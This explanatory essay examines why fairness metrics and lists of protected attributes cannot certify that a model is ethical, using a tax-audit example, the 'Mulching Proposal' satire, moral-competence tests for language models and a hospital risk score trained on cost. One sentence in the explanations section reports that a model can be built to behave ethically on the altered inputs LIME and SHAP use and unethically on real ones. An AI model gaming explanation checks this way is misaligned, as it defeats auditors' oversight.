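# Limits of fairness metrics and protected-attribute lists for judging whether a model is ethical

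## Fairness metrics, protected attributes and the argument for human review

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use statistical models, which learn patterns from past records, to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, extra care or an inspection. To check whether a model treats people fairly, developers and auditors usually compute a fairness metric, a number that compares the model's decisions or errors across groups such as women and men. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain models in terms people can understand, often argue that no such number can establish that a model behaves ethically. They argue that ethics has no exact measure and that any list of groups to compare will be incomplete, so people must also examine the model's reasons.

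### What the metrics measure

Most of the common fairness metrics can be calculated from one small table. Suppose a tax office uses a model to flag returns likely to contain a serious error, and auditors then check every return by hand, flagged or not. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All returns | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged, real error | 40 | 20 |
| Flagged, no error | 10 | 5 |
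| Not flagged, real error | 10 | 5 |
| Not flagged, no error | 40 | 70 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 20% |

Let G be a person's group, Y whether the return has a real error (1 if it does, 0 if not) and Ŷ the model's decision (1 for a flag). The selection rate is the share of a group that the model flags, P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g). It is 50% in group A and 25% in group B. Demographic parity means equal selection rates. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to a software package for measuring fairness, gives two ways to measure a departure from parity: the highest rate minus the lowest (here 25 percentage points) or the lowest divided by the highest (here 0.5). Selection is bad news here, where it means an audit, but it can be good news elsewhere, such as an interview in hiring.

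The false positive rate is the share of people whose returns were fine but whom the model flagged anyway, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g). It is 10 out of 50 in group A and 5 out of 75 in group B. The false discovery rate divides the same number of wrongly flagged people by everyone flagged, P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 1, G = g). It is 10 out of 50 in group A and 5 out of 25 in group B, or 20% in both. (Some authors report its complement, the positive predictive value; *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that if one is equal across groups, so is the other.) An inspector who opens a flagged file is therefore equally likely to be wasting time whichever group it came from, but the same model is three times as likely to flag a blameless person in group A as one in group B.

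Many models produce a score R between 0 and 1, which people then use to make a decision. Calibration by group means that a score can be read as a probability in every group: P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r. If the tax model gave every flagged return a score of 0.8, that score would be calibrated in both groups, since 80% of flagged returns have errors in each. A single score for all unflagged returns could not be calibrated in both, because 20% of them have errors in group A and only 6.7% in group B. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, points out that ordinary training often yields approximate calibration by group with no special effort, provided the model can detect group membership. A vendor's report of calibration by group may therefore show little more than that the training worked.

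These differences arise because the groups have different base rates, meaning the share of each group that truly has the property in question. The base rate is 50% in group A and 25% in group B. When base rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise all these metrics at once.

The "real errors" column in any such table is a label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and it can differ from what the model's users care about. Equal error rates mean very little if the label is bad. The table also doesn't show how the numbers arose. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The carelessly chosen recruits will do worse on average, and their group will acquire a bad record.

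### Protected attributes, proxies and debiasing

Every metric above requires the groups to be specified in advance. The groups usually come from protected attributes, which are characteristics on which law or policy forbids unjustified different treatment. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth as examples from United States law; the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which covers lending, also names marital status and age. Practitioners tend to check fewer attributes than these. *I think this is fair* (2025) reports that experts often assess a single feature such as gender, or extend the assessment to race or age to meet legal and ethical standards. Metrics, by contrast, are plentiful, and *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) counts more than 70 in one toolkit, AI Fairness 360.

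An analyst can compute a selection rate for any group, legally protected or not, as long as someone has thought of the group and recorded who belongs to it. Fairlearn prefers the term "sensitive feature" partly because the groups need not be legally protected, and gives the example of whether someone is a native speaker of a particular language.

Deleting a protected attribute from a model's inputs often fails to prevent discrimination, because other inputs act as proxies, meaning permitted inputs, such as a postcode or a college, that carry information about the attribute. Each proxy may be weak. In the textbook's example, visits to the website Pinterest had a small correlation with being female in the United States, far too small to guess anyone's sex from. But many weak proxies combined can reveal a person's group. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by a fifth of a standard deviation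 on each of many independent, normally distributed inputs. With one input, the best possible guess of a person's group is right about 54% of the time. With 100 inputs it is right about 84% of the time, and with 400, nearly 98%. A model trained without the attribute can therefore infer it from the remaining inputs, if doing so improves its predictions, and make essentially the same decisions as a model trained with it.

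Deleting protected attributes can also cause problems. Some medical treatment legitimately depends on race, where race correlates with an underlying cause, and making treatment independent of race can harm patients. An office that removes the group column from its records can no longer fill in the table.

Debiasing changes a model to shrink a measured difference between groups, and developers can do it at three stages. They can transform the input data so that, taken together, the inputs carry no information about the attribute. Any model later trained on those inputs will then also be independent of the attribute. They can add the fairness criterion as a constraint during training, which tends to preserve the most accuracy but requires access to the raw data and the training pipeline. Or they can leave the model alone and adjust its outputs. The tax office, for instance, could require a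 higher score before flagging anyone in group A. This works even on a model bought from a vendor who reveals nothing about its workings, though people often object that it openly sets different thresholds for different groups. (With a language model, developers can also write an instruction not to discriminate.) At all three stages, the textbook's methods start from a named attribute, so they do not correct for attributes missing from the list.

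### Explanations, and what makes one faithful

An explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) surveys ways to explain the outputs of trained language models, and four kinds of explanation from that literature matter most here.

One kind of explanation puts weights on the inputs. For a model that scores résumés, each word gets a number for how much it counted. A popular method called LIME gets these numbers by making many altered copies of the résumé, recording the model's output on each, and fitting a simple weighted formula to the results. The formula's weights are the explanation. Counterfactual examples present an altered résumé that would have received the opposite decision, to show what had to change. Written reasoning is a prose explanation, generated by the model itself or another model,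 of why the applicant passed or failed. Researchers can also study internal representations, the numbers inside the network between input and output, for example by testing whether a simple classifier can predict some property of the text from them.

A faithful explanation reports what caused the model's output. Suppose a model rejects an applicant because of their postcode, then writes that the applicant lacked experience. That explanation is unfaithful, even if it is persuasive and the applicant did lack experience.

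This is hard to test because nobody has an independent record of the model's logic to compare with. When an explanation assigns weights to inputs, a common check is to delete the words with high weights and see whether the prediction changes. But a résumé with missing words is unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. More worryingly, the survey reports that developers can exploit the altered inputs that LIME and a related method, SHAP, rely on. A developer can build a model that behaves ethically on the altered copies and unethically on real inputs, so that the explanations hide its unethical behavior.

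Madsen and colleagues observe that more abstract explanations are usually easier to understand but may reflect the model less closely. People want one or two causes, not thousands, so an explanation for them has to omit some of what the model did.

### The argument in steps

The survey sets out the case for human review in two short paragraphs. Its steps are these:

1. Ethical behaviour means behaviour in line with common ethical and moral values, and no exact measure of that exists.
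2. Some ethical concerns, such as discrimination, may still be measurable, and developers can then address them with fairness metrics and debiasing. This often requires a finite list of protected attributes.
3. Such a list will likely be incomplete.
4. People should therefore judge the model qualitatively. An ethics review committee, for example, could inspect its explanations.

The last step calls for qualitative review, in which people examine and judge a model, its explanations or its purpose without reducing the question to a score. The survey qualifies its wording with "often" and "likely", and it acknowledges in step 2 that metrics are useful.

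The argument comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), who asked in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* when people need explanations from a machine learning system. They noted that many systems, such as those that sort mail by postal code, work without them. They argued that the need arises from incompleteness in the problem formalization, meaning that the goal written down for the machine leaves out part of what people want. This differs from uncertainty, which engineers can quantify and reason about, as they do when estimating a missile's position. They can't quantify the effect of a consideration that was never included in the calculation. Doshi-Velez and Kim's ethical example was a "fair" classifier for loan approval. The notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode in full, and even a developer who protects specific classes may face biases that nobody considered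 beforehand. For example, researchers noticed unintended gender bias in word embeddings, the numerical representations of words that language models use, only after the embeddings had been built. Doshi-Velez and Kim described explanations as one of the ways to make such gaps visible.

Step 1 has fairly wide support. Fairlearn, a project that computes these metrics, says that nobody can observe fairness directly and that people dispute its meaning. It also warns that group metrics leave out individual experience and the fairness of procedures. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues that even with more metrics, someone still has to justify which of them deserves attention in a given application.

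Smola and Smola (2026) went further in *The Pokémon Theorem* and proved a version of the point. Many fairness criteria compare the average of some quantity in two groups. Smola and Smola represent the whole difference between the groups' data as an arrow, δ, in a space with many dimensions, and each criterion as a direction, v. The criterion holds when the arrow is perpendicular to that direction, or ⟨v, δ⟩ = 0. If the groups differ but pass every check on a finite list, δ is perpendicular to every direction on the list, and a new criterion along δ itself will fail. For example, two groups with the same average income but a different spread of incomes pass a comparison of averages and can fail a comparison of how many people fall below some line. A longer list of well-chosen criteria shrinks the worst remaining gap, but never to zero.

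The theorem is sound, but it guarantees only that the checklist will miss some statistical difference between the groups. It doesn't show that the difference matters morally. It also takes the two groups as given, so it supports the claim that metrics cannot certify fairness, but not step 3, which concerns groups and traits that nobody listed.

### Hiring filters outside any list

The best-known examples for step 3 come from a later paper with three of the same authors, *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that people would still need explanations even if developers could make models accurate, unbiased and fair enough, because bias and fairness metrics always measure attributes that someone already knows about. Records of those attributes can be hard to get, since most of the world heavily regulates their collection. An explanation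 often needs no such records. If it shows that the word "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" counted towards a hiring recommendation, a reader can suspect bias without knowing any applicant's sex.

Unlike that example, the paper's other two involve no attribute protected by anti-discrimination law. A hospital hiring people to enter patient data into a computer accepted only candidates with programming experience, and an employer rejected applicants for a clerk's job who did not mention floor-buffing. Madsen and colleagues conclude that only "qualitative explanations and investigations" can reveal biases this specific.

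These examples come from Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School, who described them to the *Wall Street Journal*. *Companies Need More Workers. Why Do They Reject Millions of Résumés?* (Fuller, 2021) mentions hospitals that scanned nurses' résumés for "computer programming", and *Recruiters stalk a certain kind of engineer* (Peck, 2021) relays the remark about retail clerks and floor-buffing. The research behind the remarks, *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), included a survey of more than 8,000 workers and 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. None of these accounts mentions anyone reading a model's explanation. Recruiters chose the keywords and set the filters themselves, as Fuller told an interviewer in the Harvard Gazette's *Answer to U.S. labor shortage? 'Hidden' workforce* (2021). The cases are therefore good evidence that a list of protected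 attributes misses real harms, but much weaker evidence that model explanations would have found them.

Fairness metrics may still detect some filters of this sort. Fuller said in the same interview that half of American companies screen out people with a gap of more than six months in their work history. That rule names no protected attribute either, but it excludes people who left work to raise children or because of illness, so comparing selection rates by sex or disability might well reveal part of the harm. The floor-buffing filter is harder to detect because it does not seem to single out any listed group, and an employer who never hires the rejected clerks has no record of how well they would have done.

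In the survey, 88% of employers agreed that their process screened out qualified high-skills candidates because those candidates did not match the exact criteria in the job description, so these employers knew about the problem, at least in general terms. Fuller attributed it to companies mostly rewarding recruiters for filling posts quickly and cheaply, which better explanations of the software would not change.

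Madsen and colleagues also concede that once a person has identified a bias, metrics can quantify the damage, and a company can build them into its routine quality checks to prevent a repeat. For example, an employer that learns about the floor-buffing rule can count how many otherwise qualified clerks it turned away and check whether it has stopped doing so.

### Two claims that can come apart

The argument for human review combines two claims. The first is that fairness metrics, with any finite list of attributes, are not enough to show that a model is ethical. The second is that people who inspect explanations will catch what the metrics miss. Steps 1 to 3 support only the first claim, which could be true even if explanations were useless. For inspection to fill the gap, the explanation must be faithful, the unfair factor must be among the few causes it shows, and the reader must recognise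 that factor as unfair and be able to act.

Madsen and colleagues, who make the argument for human review, are among those who doubt that existing explanations of models are faithful. Their 2024 paper uses the limits of metrics to show why interpretability matters, but its central section describes how poorly existing methods perform. Researchers propose a way of weighting inputs and others debunk it, and supposedly faithful methods give conflicting explanations of the same model. Some tests of internal representations find linguistic structure just as readily in an untrained network. The paper also found little evidence that written reasoning reflected how models reach their answers, and later experiments on language models that screen applicants found factors that shift decisions without appearing in the reasoning. Madsen and colleagues call for new kinds of interpretability, which is consistent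 with their argument but leaves the ethics committee of step 4 short of reliable material to inspect.

Faithful explanations might also be of the wrong kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish explanations of a single decision from explanations of a model's general patterns, and suggest that detecting bias may call for the second kind. A committee that reads rejections one at a time could find each one reasonable and never notice that they fall mostly on one group, which comparing selection rates across groups would show.

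Researchers can test whether review helps. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed giving the explanations to people doing the real task and checking whether they find more errors or discriminate less, with human-written explanations as the baseline. Madsen and colleagues reported in their survey that research on language models rarely includes such trials, because they take a long time and must be redone for each application.

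## A satirical proposal that meets fairness standards and is plainly wrong

A model can pass a fairness test that compares groups even if nobody should have built it. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) makes this point through a satirical research paper. Its invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries, grinds elderly people into a nutrient slurry and sells it as food, to address both population ageing and the loss of farmland. The company began with volunteers, whose families it paid, but soon ran short of them. It then built an algorithm that searches social media and communications data for people with few social ties, uses computer vision on their photographs to pick out those who look over 60, and sends drones to collect them.

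Focus groups reacted badly to the plan, so the company asked the researchers to calm everyone down. The researchers set about making the algorithm fair, accountable and transparent, which were prominent standards in research on the ethics of algorithms.

### The three repairs

The researchers first tested the algorithm for fairness, using 900 images of employees and their relatives from six racial groups and five gender categories. It tagged white cisgender (not transgender) men for mulching far more often than most other people. The company's engineers collected data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, transgender people and people of colour, and added it to the model.

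| Share tagged for mulching | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White cisgender men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| White cisgender women | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| African-American cisgender men | 26.9% | 46.9% |
| Hawaiian and Pacific Islander non-binary people | 0.7% | 47.0% |
| Highest minus lowest, all 30 groups | 43.9 points | 15.7 points |
| Lowest divided by highest, all 30 groups | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Average of the 30 rates | 9.0% | 49.6% |

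The model is now much closer to demographic parity by both of Fairlearn's measures, but white men face the same risk as before and everyone else faces a higher one. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) explain in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* that equality can come from making the better-off worse off without helping anybody.

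The audit also never compares people by age, although the company selects its victims by age and some laws prohibit age discrimination. Adding age to the list of protected attributes would expose an enormous disparity, but the company could remove it by mulching young people too.

For accountability, the researchers let people contest mistakes. The drone announces its decision, and anyone who objects within ten seconds speaks to a human operator. The operator explains the classification, asks whether the algorithm overlooked anything about the person's age or usefulness to society, and confirms or reverses the decision. Afterwards, relatives receive the serial numbers of the food products and have 30 days to appeal. The company will supply a replacement elderly person at a discount. This process could save a 50-year-old who looks 70, or someone whose friends don't use social media, but not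 a lonely 70-year-old whom the algorithm has classified correctly.

For transparency, the drone lists every variable the algorithm considered, such as phone records and the number of birthday cards from relatives, with the person's score on each. The company also puts up warning signs, opens a website where anyone can try the model, and gives up its right to sue outside researchers who examine the software. None of these measures allows a person to refuse to go with the drone.

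These two repairs supply much of what advocates of human review ask for. The list of variables and scores is an explanation, and nothing in the story suggests it is unfaithful. The operator is a human reviewer who can overrule the model. The killing continues because the operator only checks whether the model applied the company's rule correctly. The focus groups had objected before any audit, based only on a description of the plan. In this story, people identify the problem through qualitative review of the plan's purpose rather than review of the model's explanations.

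A defender of accountability could fairly object that ten seconds with a drone is a parody, and that real accountability would include a right to say no. The strength of the satire's criticism of accountability and transparency therefore depends on how much one takes those standards to require, but its criticism of fairness metrics doesn't depend on this.

### What equal treatment leaves open

Demographic parity requires all groups to have the same selection rate, c, but allows c to be any number from 0 to 1. Parity therefore holds whether the company mulches nobody (c = 0) or everybody (c = 1). Equal treatment constrains how a burden is distributed across groups, but not how large the burden is or whether anyone may impose it.

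Comparing error rates doesn't help either. To count false positives, the auditors need a label, which here would be "old and with few social ties". A false positive is then someone who is selected for mulching but doesn't fit that description, and everyone who does fit it and gets mulched counts as a success.

A longer list of protected attributes would not solve this problem. If the company drew names at random from the whole population, selection rates and false positive rates would be equal, on average, across groups defined by any attribute. The employer who rejected clerks for not mentioning floor-buffing harmed a group that nobody had listed, but mulching would pass the fairness tests even if the list were complete.

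Although the case is invented, one coherent counterexample is enough to refute the claim that any system that treats groups equally is ethical. It can't show how often bad systems pass audits.

### Whether a pass reads as approval

One could object that nobody makes that general claim, and this is largely true of researchers who write carefully about metrics. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey of responses to clashing definitions of fairness, describes the metrics as necessarily incomplete and cites Powles and Nissenbaum for the point that a slightly fairer way of doing something unethical is still unethical.

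The people who use the results may be less careful. *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* (2021) notes that fairness toolkits produce "pass/fail" reports, and warns that these may create false confidence in flawed algorithms. It quotes one practitioner's complaint that the toolkits "make everything look clear-cut". This evidence is thin, since neither the warning nor the complaint measures how often managers or regulators treat a pass as permission to go ahead. Still, a report that lists every metric but leaves out the system's purpose gives readers no prompt to ask about that purpose. Some people ask anyway, as welfare recipients in Amsterdam did about a fraud-detection model.

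Logan-Nolan wants the audit because it will reassure customers. Keyes and colleagues end by imagining critics who accuse them of lending the company scientific approval. One can defend fairness metrics by saying they were never meant to cover all of ethics, but that doesn't justify using them to certify that a system is ethical.

### Three views of what metrics are for

Critics of fairness metrics disagree about what to do with them. In *Four Bottomless Errors and the Collapse of Statistical Fairness*, Brusseau wants researchers to stop and delete their work. Brusseau argues that fairness has had a stable definition since Aristotle: treat equals equally, and unequals unequally in proportion to their differences. In Brusseau's view, researchers in statistical fairness instead define fairness by starting with formulas. They therefore mistake fairness for equality, although hiring and admissions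 exist to treat people differently. They adopt one party's perspective and erase another's, as when a rule that spares harmless defendants from jail also releases some who go on to hurt people. They treat disproportions between groups as bias. They also start with fixed groups, when they should treat individuals fairly and see which groups emerge.

Brusseau's most telling example comes from a talk by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg. Women get breast cancer far more often than men, so even a good test will give more women false alarms. Doctors who wanted to equalise false alarms without missing more cancers in women would have to misdiagnose men on purpose. Logan-Nolan's engineers did much the same.

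The complaint about disproportion is weaker. ProPublica, a news outlet, accused a criminal risk score of racial bias after comparing false positive rates. Brusseau says that by this logic, hiring in computing must be unfair to men, since more men apply and so more are turned down. That doesn't follow, because a rate adjusts for the size of the group.

Instead of using group metrics, Brusseau would compare every individual with every other and look for inconsistencies. An algorithm that was always wrong could still be perfectly fair by this standard. Logan-Nolan could pass the test by collecting every lonely person over 60. Brusseau could correctly answer that loneliness has no bearing on who may be killed, but that is a moral judgement about the purpose, which a consistency check can't produce.

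Other critics would keep the metrics but consider their limits permanent. In their view, better engineering can't fix bad labels, missing records or biases that nobody thought of, and it can't make people fit neat categories. Averages can also hide differences between subgroups. Suppose a model selects 25 of 100 lighter-skinned men, 75 of 100 lighter-skinned women, 75 of 100 darker-skinned men and 25 of 100 darker-skinned women. The selection rate is 50% for men, women, lighter-skinned people and darker-skinned people, yet darker-skinned women are selected only a third as often as darker-skinned men. Auditors can check every combination of attributes, but the groups soon become too small. The mulching audit used 900 images across 30 combinations, an average of 30 each, and ten yes-or-no attributes would make 1,024 combinations. These critics still value the metrics as one tool among several,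 because large datasets can reveal patterns that no single case would show.

In the diagnostic view, which *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* attributes to Abebe and colleagues, auditors use metrics to detect flagrant unfairness but never to certify that a system is fair. A bad result is a reason to investigate, even though a good one proves little. By this standard the first mulching audit was useful, since its lopsided result should have led someone to examine the whole scheme. The engineers adjusted the number instead. Weerts and colleagues warn that fairness metrics are especially prone to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

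Even when used for diagnosis, fairness metrics can conflict mathematically. COMPAS is a score that helped judges in Florida decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica objected that, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants had received higher scores than white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the score was equally predictive for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that an imperfect score can't satisfy both sides when base rates differ. Suppose a score is calibrated, so that a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of people in the group without the property being predicted, and y the average score of people with it. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in two groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y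 = 1.

In the tax office example, p/(1 − p) is 1 for group A and 1/3 for group B, so a calibrated score would have to treat the honest taxpayers, or the careless ones, differently in the two groups. When base rates differ, a toolkit that checks all of these properties will therefore flag any imperfect score, and any human who predicts risk, so somebody has to decide which flags matter.

*Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* proposes making that decision openly, using what it calls Key Ethics Indicators. An organisation first defines ethical success for the particular use, including who could be harmed and whether fundamental rights are at stake. It then identifies the inequalities behind any differences in outcome, looks for biases that the modelling adds, and plans how to correct them, perhaps by changing its own procedures. Finally, it turns its aims into numbers, calculates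 the trade-offs between several models, and chooses one. In a lending example, one model allowed the equivalent of $15.6 million more in loans than another but raised the denial rate for Black applicants by 3.8 percentage points, a trade-off that a pass/fail report would have hidden.

In the mulching case, the outcome depends on how the team answers the question about fundamental rights. If it answers honestly, it will stop there. Otherwise, it will go on to pick the model that best reflects the values of the decision-maker, Logan-Nolan.

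### Testing models for moral competence

Language models can discuss right and wrong, so researchers can also test them on ethics directly. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that existing tests mostly check whether a model's judgements match human ones. In 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published a plan for better tests in *Nature*. The plan is based on a distinction between moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026). UAB Reporter is the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy.

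Most published dilemmas are in models' training data, along with the commentary on them, so the plan calls for unfamiliar questions. Models have also given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended, so testers should vary the wording and format. They should also vary the facts. For example, a lie to one's spouse is more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but telling it on a Monday makes no difference.

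*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) showed that the choice of question affects how language models compare with people on moral dilemmas. In the first test, 590 people judged pairs of answers that six language models and members of the public had written to 12 published dilemmas. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of five skills. The team then wrote new scenarios that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and several models did significantly worse than people at finding those facts. The models are now old, but the first test is still weak because whoever writes a tidy dilemma has already picked out the relevant facts.

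Lazar, a co-author of that study, has since defended the models. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used an existing test for which philosophers had listed the points a good answer should cover. They asked models to write their own lists. Lists by three leading models captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, whereas the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68% to 72%. However, lists by four much smaller models captured 81% to 86%, so this task barely distinguishes strong models from weak ones. Zhu and Lazar also distinguish knowing the considerations from organising them into a reasonable answer.

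Both of those studies rely on people to define a good answer. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to avoid this by changing details that should not matter morally and checking whether the model still picks out the same moral features. Small changes can matter. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios and found that models' ratings then matched human ratings significantly less well. But a model that overlooked the killing in every version of the mulching plan would still pass the 2026 test, because the test checks only for consistency.

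Matching human opinion also requires deciding whose opinion to match. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models' judgments match people's when people mostly agree with each other, but fail to capture the range of views when they don't. Developers could respond by letting each community steer a model towards its own values. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), a successor to the mulching satire, applies that idea to a language model that selects people for mulching. One society might choose the elderly and another women or immigrants, so serving more people's values changes who dies, much as the fairness repair did.

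A morally competent model could refuse to help, which no fairness metric can do. But a good test score wouldn't guarantee refusal. Test scenarios describe what is at stake, whereas Logan-Nolan's algorithm receives only photographs and personal data, with no information about what will happen to the people it selects.

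## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

A system with a good purpose can still have a serious fault that a fairness metric misses, if its developers trained it to predict the wrong thing. One example is a score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the score at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

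### What the score decided

The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programs are expensive, so hospitals try to pick the patients who will benefit most, and they assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. This hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was in the top 3%. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the patient's doctor received background information and decided whether the program would help. Health systems in the United States apply such tools to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

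The model used the previous year's insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. The developer excluded race, so two patients with identical records received the same score whatever their race. The model was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

Cost was an understandable thing to predict because sicker patients usually cost more, insurers already have the figures, and the program was partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

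### Equal costs, unequal illness

The score was roughly calibrated by race for cost, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score had about the same future costs. At the median score, future costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the score with illness. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Diagnoses depend partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so the team also checked laboratory results and blood pressure. Black patients had higher cholesterol and more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

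The two results are compatible because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still lack transport or be unable to leave work, and some Black patients distrust the health system or receive worse treatment from it. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore give Black patients lower scores, on average, than equally ill white patients, and will rank some sicker Black patients below healthier white ones.

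An invented example shows how a model can pass an audit on one label and fail on another. Suppose the health system spends $3,000 a year per illness on patients in group A and $2,000 in group B. A model predicts every patient's cost perfectly, and the hospital selects anyone with a predicted cost of at least $11,000.

| Patient | Illnesses | Predicted and actual cost | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
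| A1 | 2 | $6,000 | No |
| A2 | 4 | $12,000 | Yes |
| B1 | 3 | $6,000 | No |
| B2 | 5 | $10,000 | No |
| B3 | 6 | $12,000 | Yes |

If the auditor's label is "costs at least $11,000", the model makes no mistakes in either group, so its error rates are equal. Its cost predictions are also calibrated, and both properties can hold here because prediction is perfect. If the label is "has at least four illnesses", the model flags the only such patient in group A but misses one of the two in group B. B2 has five illnesses and gets no help, while A2 has four and does. A predicted cost of $12,000 corresponds to four illnesses in group A and six in group B. In general, if the system spends s dollars per illness on a group, a predicted cost of r corresponds to r/s illnesses. Because s differs between the groups, more accurate cost predictions can't close that gap.

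In every metric that compares predictions with a label, the label counts as the truth. If the label is the wrong outcome, the metric measures only how evenly the model predicts that wrong outcome. This problem also occurs outside medicine. Risk scores in criminal justice use arrests as a proxy for crimes, and Amsterdam's welfare fraud model learned from caseworkers' past decisions.

Demographic parity doesn't use an outcome, but enforcing it here would have moved selection rates in the wrong direction. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so the score selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. An auditor checking for parity might have concluded that the score favoured Black patients, and equalising the rates would have cut their share of those selected to 12%.

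### What changed with a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction to estimate how many Black patients were excluded by the score. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which a working model would have to predict.

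The team also trained three new models on the hospital's data. All three used the same method and excluded race, but each was trained to predict a different label. One label was "avoidable cost", which is spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in top 3% | Black share of top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
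| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share nearly doubled between the first model and the last. That increase is a more realistic guide than the 46.5% figure to what changing the label can achieve.

The right label depends on the program's purpose. An insurer that wanted only to find its most expensive patients could reasonably call the original score a success. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management programs don't reduce costs overall. They mostly prevent health crises, and they increase some spending, for example on primary care. The hospital wants to know who would benefit most from the program, and the number of chronic illnesses is only a stand-in for that too.

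### How the fault came to light

Outside researchers rarely see the label a commercial model was trained to predict. This team had the label, inputs and scores, along with medical records that measured health separately from cost. They first compared the scores with patients' health, since the program was meant to help the sickest patients, and found a gap by race. They then compared the scores with costs, found almost no gap, and traced the discrepancy to unequal spending on equally sick patients.

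An explanation that listed the weights on the model's inputs would probably not have revealed the racial bias. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that it would have highlighted past costs instead. Past costs are a sensible input for predicting future costs, and race was not an input, so nothing on the list would have looked suspicious. The explanation could have described the model accurately and still not helped, because the fault lay in the relationship between cost and illness, outside the model. A careful reader might have asked why a measure of health need relied so heavily on spending, but the name of the label would have prompted the same question more directly.

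Human review of individual patients did little better. Doctors could consider anyone with a score above the 55th percentile, using information from the patient's records, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Enrolling patients at random from each band of similar scores, at the same rates, would have made the figure 18.3%, a statistically insignificant difference. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses from each band would have raised it to 26.9%. Eligibility rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors were not responsible for the whole shortfall. The racial gap was also hard for them to see because they considered patients one at a time.

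The case therefore supports qualitative review in which people ask what the label means and whether it fits the system's purpose. Such review was not enough by itself, because many people in the industry knew that these models predicted cost and considered that reasonable. Showing that the choice harmed Black patients required applying an ordinary fairness metric, calibration by race, to a better label. Race is already on every standard list of protected attributes, so a longer list would not have helped.

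### Testing whether a label is valid

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) recommends a long-standing social science approach to this problem, which is to assess construct validity, or how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. Here the score was supposed to measure need for care, which depends on health, whereas cost also depends on access to care. One test is whether the score predicts other things that should go with need, such as laboratory results, and it failed this test when compared across races. The paper also treats the low share of Black patients among those selected, about 18%, as a warning sign. This is weaker evidence, because the share was higher than in the whole sample and looks low only if one knows how much sicker the Black patients were.

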